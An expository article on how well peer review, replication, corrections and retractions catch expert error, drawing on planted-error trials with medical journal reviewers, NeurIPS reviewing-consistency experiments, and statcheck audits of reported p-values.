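# How well peer review and replication catch expert error

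## How results are checked and how the checking can be measured

In peer review, the best known of several checks on scientific error, other experts assess a manuscript before a journal or conference decides whether to publish it. After publication, readers may find mistakes, and other researchers may repeat the analysis or the whole study. Editors may then publish a correction, which amends the paper without withdrawing it, or a retraction, to warn readers to stop relying on its findings. Scientists accept most results outside their own work because of these checks, since they lack the time and data to verify everything themselves. How much trust the checks deserve is largely an empirical question. The answer depends on who does the checking, what they can see, and whether they could detect a given kind of mistake from it.

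### From submission to decision

A manuscript goes first to an editor, who may reject it without consulting anyone (a "desk rejection"). Otherwise, as the Springer Nature guide *How to peer review* describes, the editor sends it to two or more experts in the field, reads their reports, and accepts it, rejects it or asks for a revised version. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimated that of every 100 submissions to a journal, editors reject about 45 at the desk and 25 after review, and accept 30. They call these figures "undoubtedly speculative", and acceptance rates vary a good deal between journals.

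Editors decide whether to publish a manuscript, and reviewers advise them. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' guidance, *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, does not require a journal to send a manuscript for review, or to follow the reviewers' recommendations when it does. *Journal policies and editors' opinions on peer review* surveyed 322 editors in ecology, economics, medicine, physics and psychology, about a fifth of those invited. Of those who answered the relevant question, 19% thought it acceptable to alter a reviewer's report when the editor disagreed with its recommendation, and 8% thought so even without the reviewer's permission.

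At 57% of the surveyed journals, reviewers know who wrote a paper but remain anonymous to the authors; at another 36%, neither side knows who the other is. Reviewers usually see the text but not the raw data. Only 12% of editors reported a rule that authors must post their data to a trusted repository, and 57% said that their journal encouraged sharing without requiring it. Of the editors with a clear view, 95% would support a reviewer who asked for the raw data, but few would make acceptance depend on the authors' agreeing. A crystallographer writing for ASAPbio, a group that campaigns for more open publishing in biology, complains that many journals release data once an article is published but withhold them from the reviewers, who need them most. Some medical editors, however, ask an independent biostatistician to analyse trial data before they accept a study.

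Reviewers are rarely paid. Aczel and colleagues estimate that they spent about 130 million hours on 21.8 million reviews in 2020, assuming six hours per review, an average from surveys in which reviewers reported their own time. Based on their salaries, the time of US-based reviewers alone was worth about $1.5 billion. Biology Open is one of the few journals that pay. It gives reviewers £220 per manuscript if they deliver on time and the editors judge the review good enough. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* reports that the average wait for a first decision fell from 37.7 working days to just over five. These figures don't show whether paid reviewers find more errors.

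It is also not always clear that an expert wrote the review. ICMJE requires reviewers to ask the journal's permission before they use AI. At ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, the AI-detection firm Pangram Labs flagged 21% of 75,800 reviews as entirely AI-generated. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites this figure as a sign of strain.

Rejected papers are usually submitted to another journal. Aczel and colleagues estimated from survey data that the average published manuscript had been submitted to two journals, including the one that accepted it. The second journal does not usually receive the first journal's reviews, so its reviewers do not know what the first reviewers found.

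### After publication

Once a paper is out, anyone may examine it, though nobody has to. Researchers who do so can repeat the work in different ways, and the vocabulary for these has long been muddled. The Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit that has organised many such efforts, concedes that its own "Reproducibility Projects" gathered new data and so tested something else. Its current definitions, set out in Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), are these:

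- Reproducibility: the same question, the same data and the same analysis give the same result.
- Robustness: the same question and the same data give a similar result under a different but justifiable analysis.
- Replicability: the same question gives a similar result in independent data.

Suppose a study reports that a tutoring scheme raises test scores. To reproduce the result, another team runs the original analysis on the original data. To test its robustness, the team keeps the data but makes other defensible choices, for example about how to treat pupils who dropped out. To replicate it, the team tutors new pupils. A result can pass the first test and fail the last. SCORE, a programme of 865 researchers funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, applied all three tests to papers in the social and behavioural sciences. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases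 New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that the programme's various measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another. Missing data can also stall such work early, and data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers that SCORE assessed.

If someone establishes that a paper is wrong, the editor decides what to do about it. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* summarizes the criteria of that committee (COPE), which advises journals on such cases. A correction suits a small error that leaves the conclusions intact. A retraction requires clear evidence that the findings are unreliable or that there was misconduct. An expression of concern falls between the two and is a notice that credible doubts exist but the evidence is not yet conclusive. Where someone alleges misconduct, the authors' university or institute often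 investigates, and the editor acts on the outcome. Under ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct*, the authors should ideally sign the retraction themselves, but the editor may issue it without them, and the retracted article should stay publicly available with a clear label.

### Kinds of error

*Improving open and rigorous science* defines errors strictly, as actions or conclusions that are "demonstrably and unequivocally incorrect." This definition fits arithmetic mistakes better than false positives, since researchers can do everything right and still report an effect that does not exist. But a false positive is just as misleading to anyone who wants to use the result, so it is more useful here to count as an error anything that makes a published claim wrong or leaves it without support.

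The most mundane errors are slips in handling data and calculating. *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* examined 884 retraction notices in clinical and translational research. Of these, 42% described problems in generating or acquiring data, such as a misidentified cell line or wrongly entered values for six subjects, and 28% described problems in preparing or analysing data. *Opening the black box of article retractions* asked authors whose papers had been retracted because of data-management errors about the causes, and they most often cited inattention.

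Faulty design is a flaw in the plan of a study, such as a comparison group that differs from the treated group in a way that matters. *Common statistical and research design problems in manuscripts* (Fernandes-Taylor, Hyun and colleagues, 2011) reports that editors and statistical reviewers at leading medical journals said they regularly saw statistical and sampling problems in submissions, along with reporting too unclear or incomplete to judge.

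A false positive can arise from chance alone. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant if data at least as extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time when no real effect exists. About one in twenty tests of a non-existent effect will therefore give a significant result. If a team measures five unrelated outcomes and none of the effects are real, it has a 23% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁵). If the paper mentions only that outcome, readers can't tell that the team measured the others.

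Overstated conclusions claim more than the evidence supports, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause. Fabrication is inventing data, while falsification is altering real data, including by deceptively changing images. The table shows which check could in principle catch each kind of problem.

| Kind of error | Reviewer reading the text | Reproduction | Robustness test | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
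| Slip in data or calculation | Only if the printed numbers clash | Yes for analysis, no for data entry | Sometimes | Yes, indirectly |
| Faulty design | Yes | No | Only if another analysis can repair it | Only if the new study changes the design |
| False positive by chance | No, though a small sample is a warning | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Overstated conclusion | Yes | No | Yes, if the claim hangs on one analysis | Yes, if the claim is too general |
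| Fabrication | Seldom | Not if the invented data are consistent | Not reliably | The result may fail, without showing why |

Reproduction is a limited check because it starts from the original data file and inherits any problems in it. A wrongly entered or invented value gives the same wrong answer every time. In the retraction notices, problems in getting the data were more common than problems in analysing them. The notices describe only errors that somebody found, so the true mix could be different.

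Replication can catch the widest range of errors, but a failed replication does not show why it failed. The original result may have been a false positive or fabricated, the new study may have gone wrong, or the effect may hold among some people and not others. Someone normally has to examine the original records to establish fabrication, which is one reason it matters that ICMJE asks investigators to keep their primary data for at least ten years.

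### Measuring a single check

A check can miss flawed work or flag sound work. Its sensitivity is the share of flawed items it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound items it leaves unflagged. A reviewer who rejected everything would have perfect sensitivity and a specificity of zero. How far a reader can trust the papers that get through depends on both measures and on the base rate, which is the share of items that were flawed before the check.

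Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of flawed papers that a journal rejects, and *p* the share of sound papers that it accepts. If rejection counts as the flag, *s* is the journal's sensitivity and *p* its specificity. Flawed papers that get through make up a fraction *b*(1 − *s*) of all submissions, and sound papers that get through make up (1 − *b*)*p*. The share of accepted papers that are flawed is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

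*b*(1 − *s*) / [*b*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *b*)*p*]

With illustrative values of *b* = 0.30, *s* = 0.60 and *p* = 0.70, a journal that receives 1,000 submissions gets 300 flawed papers and 700 sound ones. It rejects 180 of the flawed papers and accepts the other 120, along with 490 of the sound ones. It therefore publishes 610 papers, of which 120, or about 20%, are flawed. Review has cut the share of flawed papers from 30% to about 20%, which is probably a smaller gain than most people would expect from a journal that "rejects 60% of flawed papers".

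The result depends heavily on the inputs. For the same journal, about 6% of accepted papers are flawed if the base rate is 10%, and 36% if it is 50%. Two fields with equally good reviewers could therefore have literatures of very different quality. If the journal rejected flawed papers at the same rate as sound ones (*s* = 0.30), the share would stay at 30%, even if authors found the process severe. A high rejection rate is therefore not evidence of a good filter. Editors also reject sound papers for reasons unrelated to error. ICMJE's guidance allows them to consider, for example, whether a manuscript suits the journal. Such rejections lower *p* without raising *s*.

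Because rejected papers can be resubmitted elsewhere, the journal system filters out flawed papers less effectively than one journal's results suggest. In the example, the journal rejects 180 flawed papers and 210 sound ones. Suppose they all go unchanged to a second journal with the same *s* and *p*. It accepts 72 of the flawed papers and 147 of the sound ones, so a third of the papers it accepts from this pool are flawed. Across both journals, the flawed share of accepted papers rises from 20% to 23%, and with endless resubmission it would return to the original 30%. Authors often improve a manuscript between journals, and to the extent that they do, the calculation overstates the rise.

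### What further reviewers add

Journals consult more than one reviewer partly in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 0.29 probability of finding a given error. Reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* found major errors planted in a test manuscript at about that rate in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008). If the reviewers succeed or fail independently, the probability that all three miss the error is 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.36, so at least one finds it 64% of the time.

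Independence is a strong assumption, and it can fail even when the reviewers never speak to each other. Engineers encountered this problem with software. To make a critical program reliable, they can have separate teams write several versions of it, in the hope that the versions will not all fail at once. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) worked out the mathematics of versions that fail together. In its summary of this line of work, *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) explains that some inputs are hard for everyone, so failures coincide however separately the teams wrote their versions.

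The same is plausibly true of manuscripts. Suppose half of all errors are easy, so that a reviewer finds each with probability 0.55, and half are hard, with probability 0.03. The average is still 0.29, so a study of single reviewers would give the same result as if all errors were equally easy to find. But three reviewers now find 91% of the easy errors and 9% of the hard ones, or 50% overall, instead of the 64% they would find if all errors were equally easy. Adding more reviewers does not help much. Ten find 63%, because they catch nearly all the easy errors but only 26% of the hard ones.

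The size of the loss depends on how much errors vary in difficulty. If *q* is the chance that a reviewer misses a particular error, two reviewers both miss it with probability *q*². The average of *q*² over all errors equals the square of the average *q* plus the variance of *q*. In the example that is 0.504 + 0.068 = 0.572, so two reviewers find 43% of errors, rather than the 50% they would find if their misses were independent. The variance term is the loss from correlated errors, meaning mistakes that several checkers tend to make on the same items. It is zero only if every error is equally hard to find.

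Some errors may be hard for every reviewer to catch. If none of the three sees the raw data file, for example, they are all very unlikely to notice a wrongly entered value in it, and a fourth reader of the same text will do no better. Shared training could have a similar effect if a whole field has learned the same mistaken method. Reviewers can miss the same error for either reason even if they never confer, and few journals encourage them to confer (2% in the survey of editors).

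So a different sort of checker can be more useful than another good one. Suppose someone with the opposite strengths, such as a statistician with access to the data, replaces one of the three reviewers. The new reviewer finds hard errors with probability 0.55 and easy ones with probability 0.03, and is no better on average than the one who left. The three together now find 69% of errors, more than three independent reviewers would. These figures are invented, but the reasoning applies to any group of checkers, human or AI.

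### Noticed, recorded, relied on

Saying an error was "caught" can mean that someone noticed it, that there is a public record of it, or that people stopped relying on the result. Each needs different evidence. Experiments with planted errors measure only whether people notice them, while counts of corrections and retractions measure the public record. Finding out whether people stopped relying on a result requires looking at what they cite and do afterwards.

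Reviewers and critics can find an error without readers learning of it. A reviewer may identify a fatal flaw and persuade the editor to reject the paper, which then appears in another journal with the flaw intact. Editors must keep reviewers' criticisms confidential, and only 1% of editors surveyed said that their journal published the reports, so readers of the second journal will probably never learn of the objection. Criticism made after publication can also fail to reach readers. *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis* (2010) argued that a series of papers in leading medical and psychological journals rested on fundamental statistical errors. Two medical journals rejected the critique without sending it for review, including *BMJ*, which had published a paper in the series. Another journal involved accepted critiques only if they came with new data. Readers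 of those journals therefore did not see the objection beside the original, whether or not it was correct.

Editors may be slow to publish a notice even after they accept that a paper is wrong, and people keep reading the paper in the meantime. Under COPE's 2025 guidelines, editors should not hold back a retraction because authors are uncooperative or an institution has not finished its inquiry. Andrew Grey, a researcher in Auckland whose complaints have led to many retractions, told Retraction Watch in *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* that the notice can still take many months to appear after the decision to retract.

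A public record does not undo the use others have already made of a result. If a systematic review has pooled a study that is later retracted, the pooled estimate still contains the bad data until somebody recalculates it. COPE's criteria now list this as a separate ground for retracting the review, if its conclusions depend on the retracted study. In principle, specialists may also quietly stop believing a finding that no journal has corrected, while people outside the specialty go on using it.

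## Controlled experiments on peer reviewers

A reviewer's report doesn't show how many errors the reviewer missed. To measure this, experimenters add known errors to a manuscript, send it to many reviewers and count how many of those errors each one reports. Researchers now use the same method to test language models, but the main trials with human reviewers took place at medical journals around 2000. In the three best-known trials, the average reviewer reported between a quarter and a third of the serious errors.

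### What reviewers found and missed

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer review*, took a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish and, with its authors' permission, introduced eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and 221 replied. The average reviewer commented on two of the eight. Nobody commented on more than five, and 16% commented on none. Neither hiding the authors' names from the reviewers nor asking the reviewers to sign their reports affected how many weaknesses they commented on.

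The trial also tested whether reviewers behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. According to its abstract in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), one group received the paper in the journal's usual way, without learning that it was a test, and did no better or worse than the rest.

For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a fictitious manuscript about a placebo-controlled trial of the drug propranolol for migraine, with 10 major and 13 minor errors. They sent it to 262 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, of whom 203 returned a review. On average, they missed two thirds of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

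Schroter, Black and colleagues recruited 607 *BMJ* reviewers for the largest of the three trials, reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004). They chose three published reports of randomised trials about ways of organising clinical work, so that reviewers from any specialty could follow them. They disguised the papers and added nine major and five minor errors to each. The reviewers received the papers one at a time, several months apart.

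| Trial | Journal | Reviews returned | Serious errors planted | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | *BMJ* | 221 | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| Baxt and colleagues | *Annals of Emergency Medicine* | 203 | 10 | about a third |
| Schroter and colleagues | *BMJ* | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 per paper | 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 (29% to 33%) |

In all three *BMJ* papers, reviewers noticed biased randomisation most often. This is a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, and it can make the groups differ from the start. Schroter and colleagues report in their 2008 analysis that over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection found it, but under 40% of the others did, so roughly half of all reviewers found it. In the first paper, reviewers found the other eight errors about a quarter of the time on average. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's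 context.

Reviewers also differed a good deal. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, gives the standard deviation for the first paper as 1.9 errors. If all reviewers had been equally able and had found errors independently, it would have been no more than about 1.4. Editors can partly tell who the better reviewers are. Callaham (1998) compared editors' routine ratings of 124 reviewers with the number of flaws each found in a test manuscript. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones.

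The *BMJ* figures probably overstate reviewers' ability in one respect. Only about half of those approached agreed to take part, and the volunteers who later dropped out had found fewer errors in the first paper than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67). On the other hand, the reviewers were unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study. Some searched for the papers and found the published originals. A few of these reviewers assumed that the paper must be good, while others guessed that someone had tampered with it and looked harder.

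### The effect of training

The *BMJ* trial mainly tested whether a short course would help reviewers. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. A second group received the same material as a self-teaching package, and a third received nothing. Of those who attended the workshop, 81% expected their reviews to improve.

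On the second paper, two to three months later, the self-taught group found 3.14 of the nine major errors and the workshop group 2.96, about one more than the 2.13 found by the untrained reviewers. By the third paper, some six months after that, the untrained group had improved to 2.71, while the self-taught group found 3.37 and the workshop group 3.18. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for earlier performance. Editors who rated the reviews on a five-point scale saw even less benefit. They scored the self-taught group 0.29 points higher than the untrained group on the second paper, less than the 0.4 the researchers had set in advance as a worthwhile difference, and this advantage had also disappeared by the third.

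The one lasting effect was that self-taught reviewers recommended rejection more often. For the second paper, 92% of them did so, compared with 76% of untrained reviewers, and for the third, 91% compared with 74%. Every paper in the trial deserved rejection, so the results cannot show whether the course improved reviewers' judgment or simply made them more severe.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers, including the *BMJ* trial. The other three, at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, tested training, mentoring by a senior reviewer, and feedback from editors. The pooled result showed no effect on the quality of reviews, although the trials' results varied and the estimate was imprecise.

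Longer education may be more useful. In a study of 286 pairs of reviews, also in the Peer Review Congress abstracts, reviewers with training in epidemiology or statistics wrote somewhat better reviews, by a quarter of a standard deviation, but they may also have differed from their colleagues in other ways. More recently, *Effectiveness of the researcher-led "Peerspectives" peer review training course on review quality* followed 80 doctoral students in Berlin through a course of about 18 weeks in which they reviewed real *BMJ* submissions with experienced mentors. *BMJ* editors rated their reviews before and after the course. The study had no untrained control group and no planted errors, so it cannot show whether such a course helps people find more mistakes.

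### Whether reviewers stopped early

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, reviewed the paper with eight planted weaknesses, not knowing it was an experiment. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalled telling the *BMJ* that the paper would probably never be publishable. She listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list, but they never asked. She was sure that many reviewers would also "fire a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline" and get on with their other work. The experimenters would have scored such a review three out of eight, although it told the editors all they needed to decide.

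This is a serious objection to using the counts to measure what reviewers can detect. Schroter and colleagues raised it about their own trial, where some reviewers may have stopped once they had enough to recommend rejecting a paper.

Early stopping cannot be the whole explanation, however. If it were, the reviewers who did not recommend rejection should have listed the most errors, because they had not found a reason to stop and anyone who asks for a revision has good cause to say what needs fixing. Instead, they reported fewer. The pattern was the same in the trial by Baxt and colleagues, where reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, those who asked for revisions 30%, and those who recommended acceptance 17%. Some of the rejecting reviewers may well have noticed more than they wrote down, but the reviewers who were willing to see the paper published seem to have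 missed the errors.

Still, Greenhalgh's objection suggests that it would be fairer to judge reviewers by their recommendations. By that measure, reviewers in the *BMJ* trial did better. On the second paper, 76% of untrained reviewers recommended rejection, even though they named only about two of the nine major errors. If a journal consulted two such reviewers and they judged independently, at least one would recommend rejection 94% of the time. That helps if the editor takes any recommendation to reject seriously. Editors at *Monthly Weather Review* seem to do so, according to an analysis of 500 manuscripts by Schultz (2009), as summarised by EASE, an association of science editors. So peer review is probably a decent filter for very bad papers.

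Whether peer review is a good filter depends first on how often the same reviewers would have rejected a sound paper, which none of the three trials tested. A reviewer who rejected three papers in four at random would reject flawed papers about as often as the untrained group did. Recommendations also seem to depend on more than the errors reviewers find. In the trial by Godlee and colleagues, reviewers who did not know who had written the paper found as many weaknesses as those who did, but their odds of recommending rejection were about half as high (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.0). Callaham found that how often a reviewer recommends acceptance is a poor predictor of how well that reviewer finds flaws.

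The other difficulty is that few manuscripts contain nine major errors. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that *BMJ* reviewers would not usually receive papers so poor. Even an inattentive reviewer is likely to find at least one of nine errors. If the chance of finding each is 29%, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one is 95%, compared with 29% for a paper with a single serious error.

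To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose that a reviewer recommends rejecting 76% of papers in which they find a serious error and 30% of those in which they find none. They would then reject 43% of papers with one serious error. If 30% of submissions have such an error and the journal follows the reviewer's advice, 26% of the papers it accepts will be flawed. If each flawed paper instead had nine errors and the reviewer rejected 76% of them, the figure would be 13%. The 30% rates are assumptions, and some single errors are much easier to see than others. But editors probably face competent papers with one fatal mistake more often than papers with many errors, and these trials provide the least evidence about the former.

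### Whether the result sways reviewers

Emerson, Warme, Wolf and colleagues (2010), in *Testing for the presence of positive-outcome bias in peer review*, wrote two versions of a report of a randomised trial. One reported a positive finding and the other reported no difference between the treatments. The versions were otherwise identical, including their errors. Each of 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals assessed one version.

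As EASE summarises the results, reviewers were more likely to recommend publishing the positive version and found fewer errors in it than in the no-difference version. They also gave its methods higher marks, although the two methods sections were identical. The differences were fairly large: 97% recommended publishing the positive version, against 80% for the other, and reviewers found an average of 0.41 planted errors in the positive version, against 0.85.

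The errors were equally visible in both versions, so reviewers must have read the positive one less critically or forgiven more of what they saw. This bias is worrying because false positives are positive results, so their errors are more likely to get through. The trial also fits the concern about papers with few flaws, since most reviewers found less than one error and were content to see the paper published.

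### Readers looking for contradictions

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones authors make themselves. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, avoided this problem by using a real report on 391 patients with heart failure, of whom 191 received a stem-cell treatment and 200 served as controls. They already knew of 37 discrepancies in it, meaning pairs of statements that cannot both be true. For example, the report gave 18.1% as a share of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient is half a percentage point. It gave the change in a measurement that fell from 1,546 to 1,539 as −29.3. It also included later tests on some patients whom the survival analysis listed as dead or lost to the study.

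The researchers asked 260 people in seven countries to search the tables and figures for discrepancies. Together, the readers found two that the researchers had missed, bringing the total to 39. The average reader found 4.7% of the discrepancies, and 62% found none. Of all the readers, 82% missed the most noticeable one, a significant difference between the two groups at the start of the study. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a score of −24.8 for one patient on a scale of heart-failure severity that has no negative values.

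These readers had only one task, so they are less likely to have missed errors through a reviewer's habit of stopping at the first fatal flaw. But they were a weaker group than the *BMJ*'s reviewers. Half were medical students, and the median reader spent 20 minutes. Only 30% said afterwards that they had looked for discrepancies in both of the main tables, and many had compared the treatments or thought about the conclusions instead. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time did a little better, finding 11.5%.

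The article had passed peer review, and after critics complained, the journal had examined it again with a new statistical review. The journal announced that some of the data had appeared elsewhere but did not tell readers about the internal contradictions. Cole and colleagues had been among the critics, and they chose the article because it had so many discrepancies, so it is not typical. Still, their findings cast doubt on whether readers can be relied on to spot such problems.

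Even careful readers tend to notice different things. In a companion study, *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists looked for discrepancies in each report. Of the 479 they found, 62% were noticed by only one of the three. Combining several readers' findings therefore helps catch this kind of error, though the count excludes any discrepancies that all three missed.

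### Giving reviewers a narrower task

Editors usually ask reviewers for an opinion on the whole paper, including its importance, methods, analysis and writing. Giving someone a short list of things to check might improve error detection. For *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues recruited 119 junior researchers, most of them physicians, who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. Each took a short online course and then checked one manuscript with an online tool called COBPeer.

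The tool covered eight topics from CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and what harms they observed. It also prompted users to compare the primary outcome in the manuscript with the one in the trial's public registration. A mismatch can be a sign that researchers measured several outcomes and reported as primary whichever gave a significant result.

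The 119 manuscripts had already been reviewed at 24 medical journals, by an average of 2.5 reviewers per manuscript, so the researchers could compare the juniors' answers with those reviewers' comments. Pairs of experienced systematic reviewers supplied the correct answers.

| | Journals' usual reviewers | Junior researcher with COBPeer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, incomplete reporting | 20% | 86% |
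| Specificity, incomplete reporting | 77% | 61% |
| Sensitivity, switched primary outcome | 11% | 61% |
| Specificity, switched primary outcome | 98% | 77% |

The experts judged that 36 of the manuscripts had switched their primary outcome. The usual reviewers noticed 4 of these and raised 2 false alarms, while the juniors noticed 22 and raised 19. An editor who wants to catch switched outcomes would probably accept the extra false alarms, since rechecking a manuscript against its registration takes little work.

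Across all nine topics, the usual reviewers raised a concern about 19% of the items that the experts considered inadequate and 20% of the items that the experts considered adequate. Their concerns about reporting therefore did not help an editor tell which items were deficient.

The juniors' accuracy varied by topic. On trial registration, they had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 95%. On the reporting of harms, they flagged nearly every manuscript and had a specificity of only 8%, so those flags were almost useless. Across all nine topics, about four in ten of their flags were wrong.

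Chauvin and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the juniors, who had training, a checklist and a single job. The journals' reviewers had much else to consider, and the journals had not specifically asked them to check completeness. The study is therefore poor evidence that novices review better than experts, though it is still good evidence that reviewers overlook things nobody asked them to check. The figures also measure something narrower than error detection, because a complete report can still be wrong.

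Giving the usual reviewers more information may not be enough. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* describes a trial at medical journals in which sending reviewers the registration details of the study under review did not reduce discrepancies. *Discrepancy review* (2022) instead added a reviewer whose only task was to compare the manuscript with its registration, and tried this on 21 manuscripts at two journals. Authors dealt with most of the points these reviewers raised. The study was meant only to test whether the scheme was practical, and it had no comparison group.

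There is also some support for adding a statistical reviewer to the usual clinical ones. *Statistical reviewers improve reporting in biomedical articles* randomised manuscripts at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* in 2004 and 2005, and reporting improved in those that received the extra review. The researchers measured the quality of the papers, which is closer to what readers care about than the quality of the reviews.

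### Newer evidence and the NeurIPS experiments

The best counts of what human reviewers miss still come from old, mostly medical studies. Later studies in medicine have tended to measure the completeness of reporting or the quality of reviews. Arthur, in *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, scored the published reviews of 12 articles from July 2021 and gave them a median of 4.5 out of 5 for detecting and managing errors. That is much more favourable than the results of the planted-error trials, but the scores were subjective, and without a known set of errors nobody could count what the reviewers had missed. The journal had also accepted all of the articles. Medical reviewers may have improved since the early trials, but there is little evidence either way.

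The best-known experiments outside medicine measured the consistency of peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees, neither of which knew the other's decisions. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23% of them.

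Those percentages sound modest because both committees rejected most papers. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If two committees each accepted a quarter of papers at random, they would disagree about 37.5% of all papers, and each would reject three quarters of the other's choices. The real committees agreed more often than that, but an author whose paper was accepted could not be confident that a second committee would have accepted it. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues analysed the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) and thought that a more selective conference would be even more arbitrary.

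These results don't show how often the committees were right. Conference reviewers judge soundness, but also novelty and interest, about which reasonable people can differ. Even if each paper had one correct decision, the disagreement rate would give only a minimum error rate. One committee must be wrong whenever the two disagree, so with 23% disagreement each committee would be wrong, on average, about at least 11.5% of papers. The error rate could be much higher, because both committees could be wrong about papers on which they agree.

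Reviewers can agree most where they perform worst. If only 3% of reviewers notice a certain error, any two of them will agree about it 94% of the time, nearly always because both missed it. Shared preferences have a similar effect. The orthopaedic reviewers who favoured the positive version of the manuscript would have agreed more often about that version than about the other, and they found fewer errors in it.

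## Audits of manuscripts and published papers

The manuscripts in the planted-error trials were far worse than most papers that journals receive. To learn how much error survives review in ordinary papers, researchers have compared manuscripts before and after review and searched published papers for mistakes detectable in the numbers, images or proofs.

### What review changes

Review and editing improve how authors report their work, but usually not by much. Goodman, Berlin and colleagues had experts score 111 accepted papers on 34 aspects of reporting, both as submitted and as published (*Manuscript Quality before and after Peer Review and Editing at Annals of Internal Medicine*, 1994). Scores rose on 33 of the 34 aspects, most for the discussion of limitations and the tone of the conclusions. The share of items that scored at least 3 out of 5 rose from 75% to about 82%.

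Hopewell, Collins and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials*, compared the first and final versions of 93 trial reports and read the reviewers' comments. The reports changed relatively little. Trial authors toned down a conclusion at a reviewer's request in 27 cases and added or clarified details of randomisation or blinding in another 27. But in 15 cases reviewers asked for analyses that nobody had planned before the trial, and each one is another chance of a false positive.

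Preprints, manuscripts that authors post online themselves, make it easier to compare manuscripts with their published versions. Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles in the biomedical literature*, found that published versions included about 5 percentage points more of the information they should report than the preprints did. Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, examined about 180 papers from early 2020 and found that the conclusions in the abstract changed between preprint and publication in 17% of papers on COVID-19 and 7% of the others. Most of these changes did not alter the paper's overall claim.

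Small changes between manuscripts and their published versions could mean that the manuscripts were already sound or that the reviewers missed their errors. Comparing the versions can't show which, because an error present in both does not appear as a change. The comparisons also exclude manuscripts that no journal accepted, so they don't measure what review achieves by rejecting papers. Finding the remaining errors requires a test that does not depend on the reviewers' comments.

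### Recomputing reported numbers

Psychologists usually report a statistical test as three numbers: the test statistic, the degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and the p-value, the probability that must be under 5% for a result to count as significant. A free program called statcheck finds these numbers in the text of an article, recomputes the p-value from the other two and flags any mismatch that rounding can't explain.

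Suppose an article reports *t*(28) = 1.95, *p* = 0.03. A *t* of 1.95 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.06. Statcheck would classify this as a gross inconsistency because the corrected result is no longer significant. It can't show which of the three numbers is wrong, and there may be no error at all. If the researchers had predicted the direction of the effect and run a one-sided test, 0.03 would be correct. The program therefore searches the article for phrases such as "one-tailed", but authors sometimes leave them out.

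Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals and extracted about 258,000 p-values from 16,695 of them. Half of these 16,695 articles contained an inconsistent p-value, and 13% contained a gross inconsistency, an error that changed whether a result was significant. Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant, which suggests that authors check disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones. Bakker and Wicherts (2011), in *The (mis)reporting of statistical results in psychology journals*, had earlier checked 281 articles and found gross inconsistencies in a similar share, about 15%.

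A gross inconsistency does not necessarily undermine a paper, since the affected test may be minor. These errors are easy to prevent. Nuijten and Wicherts later compared two psychology journals that had begun running statcheck on submissions with two similar journals that had not. Inconsistencies fell much more steeply at the journals that used the program.

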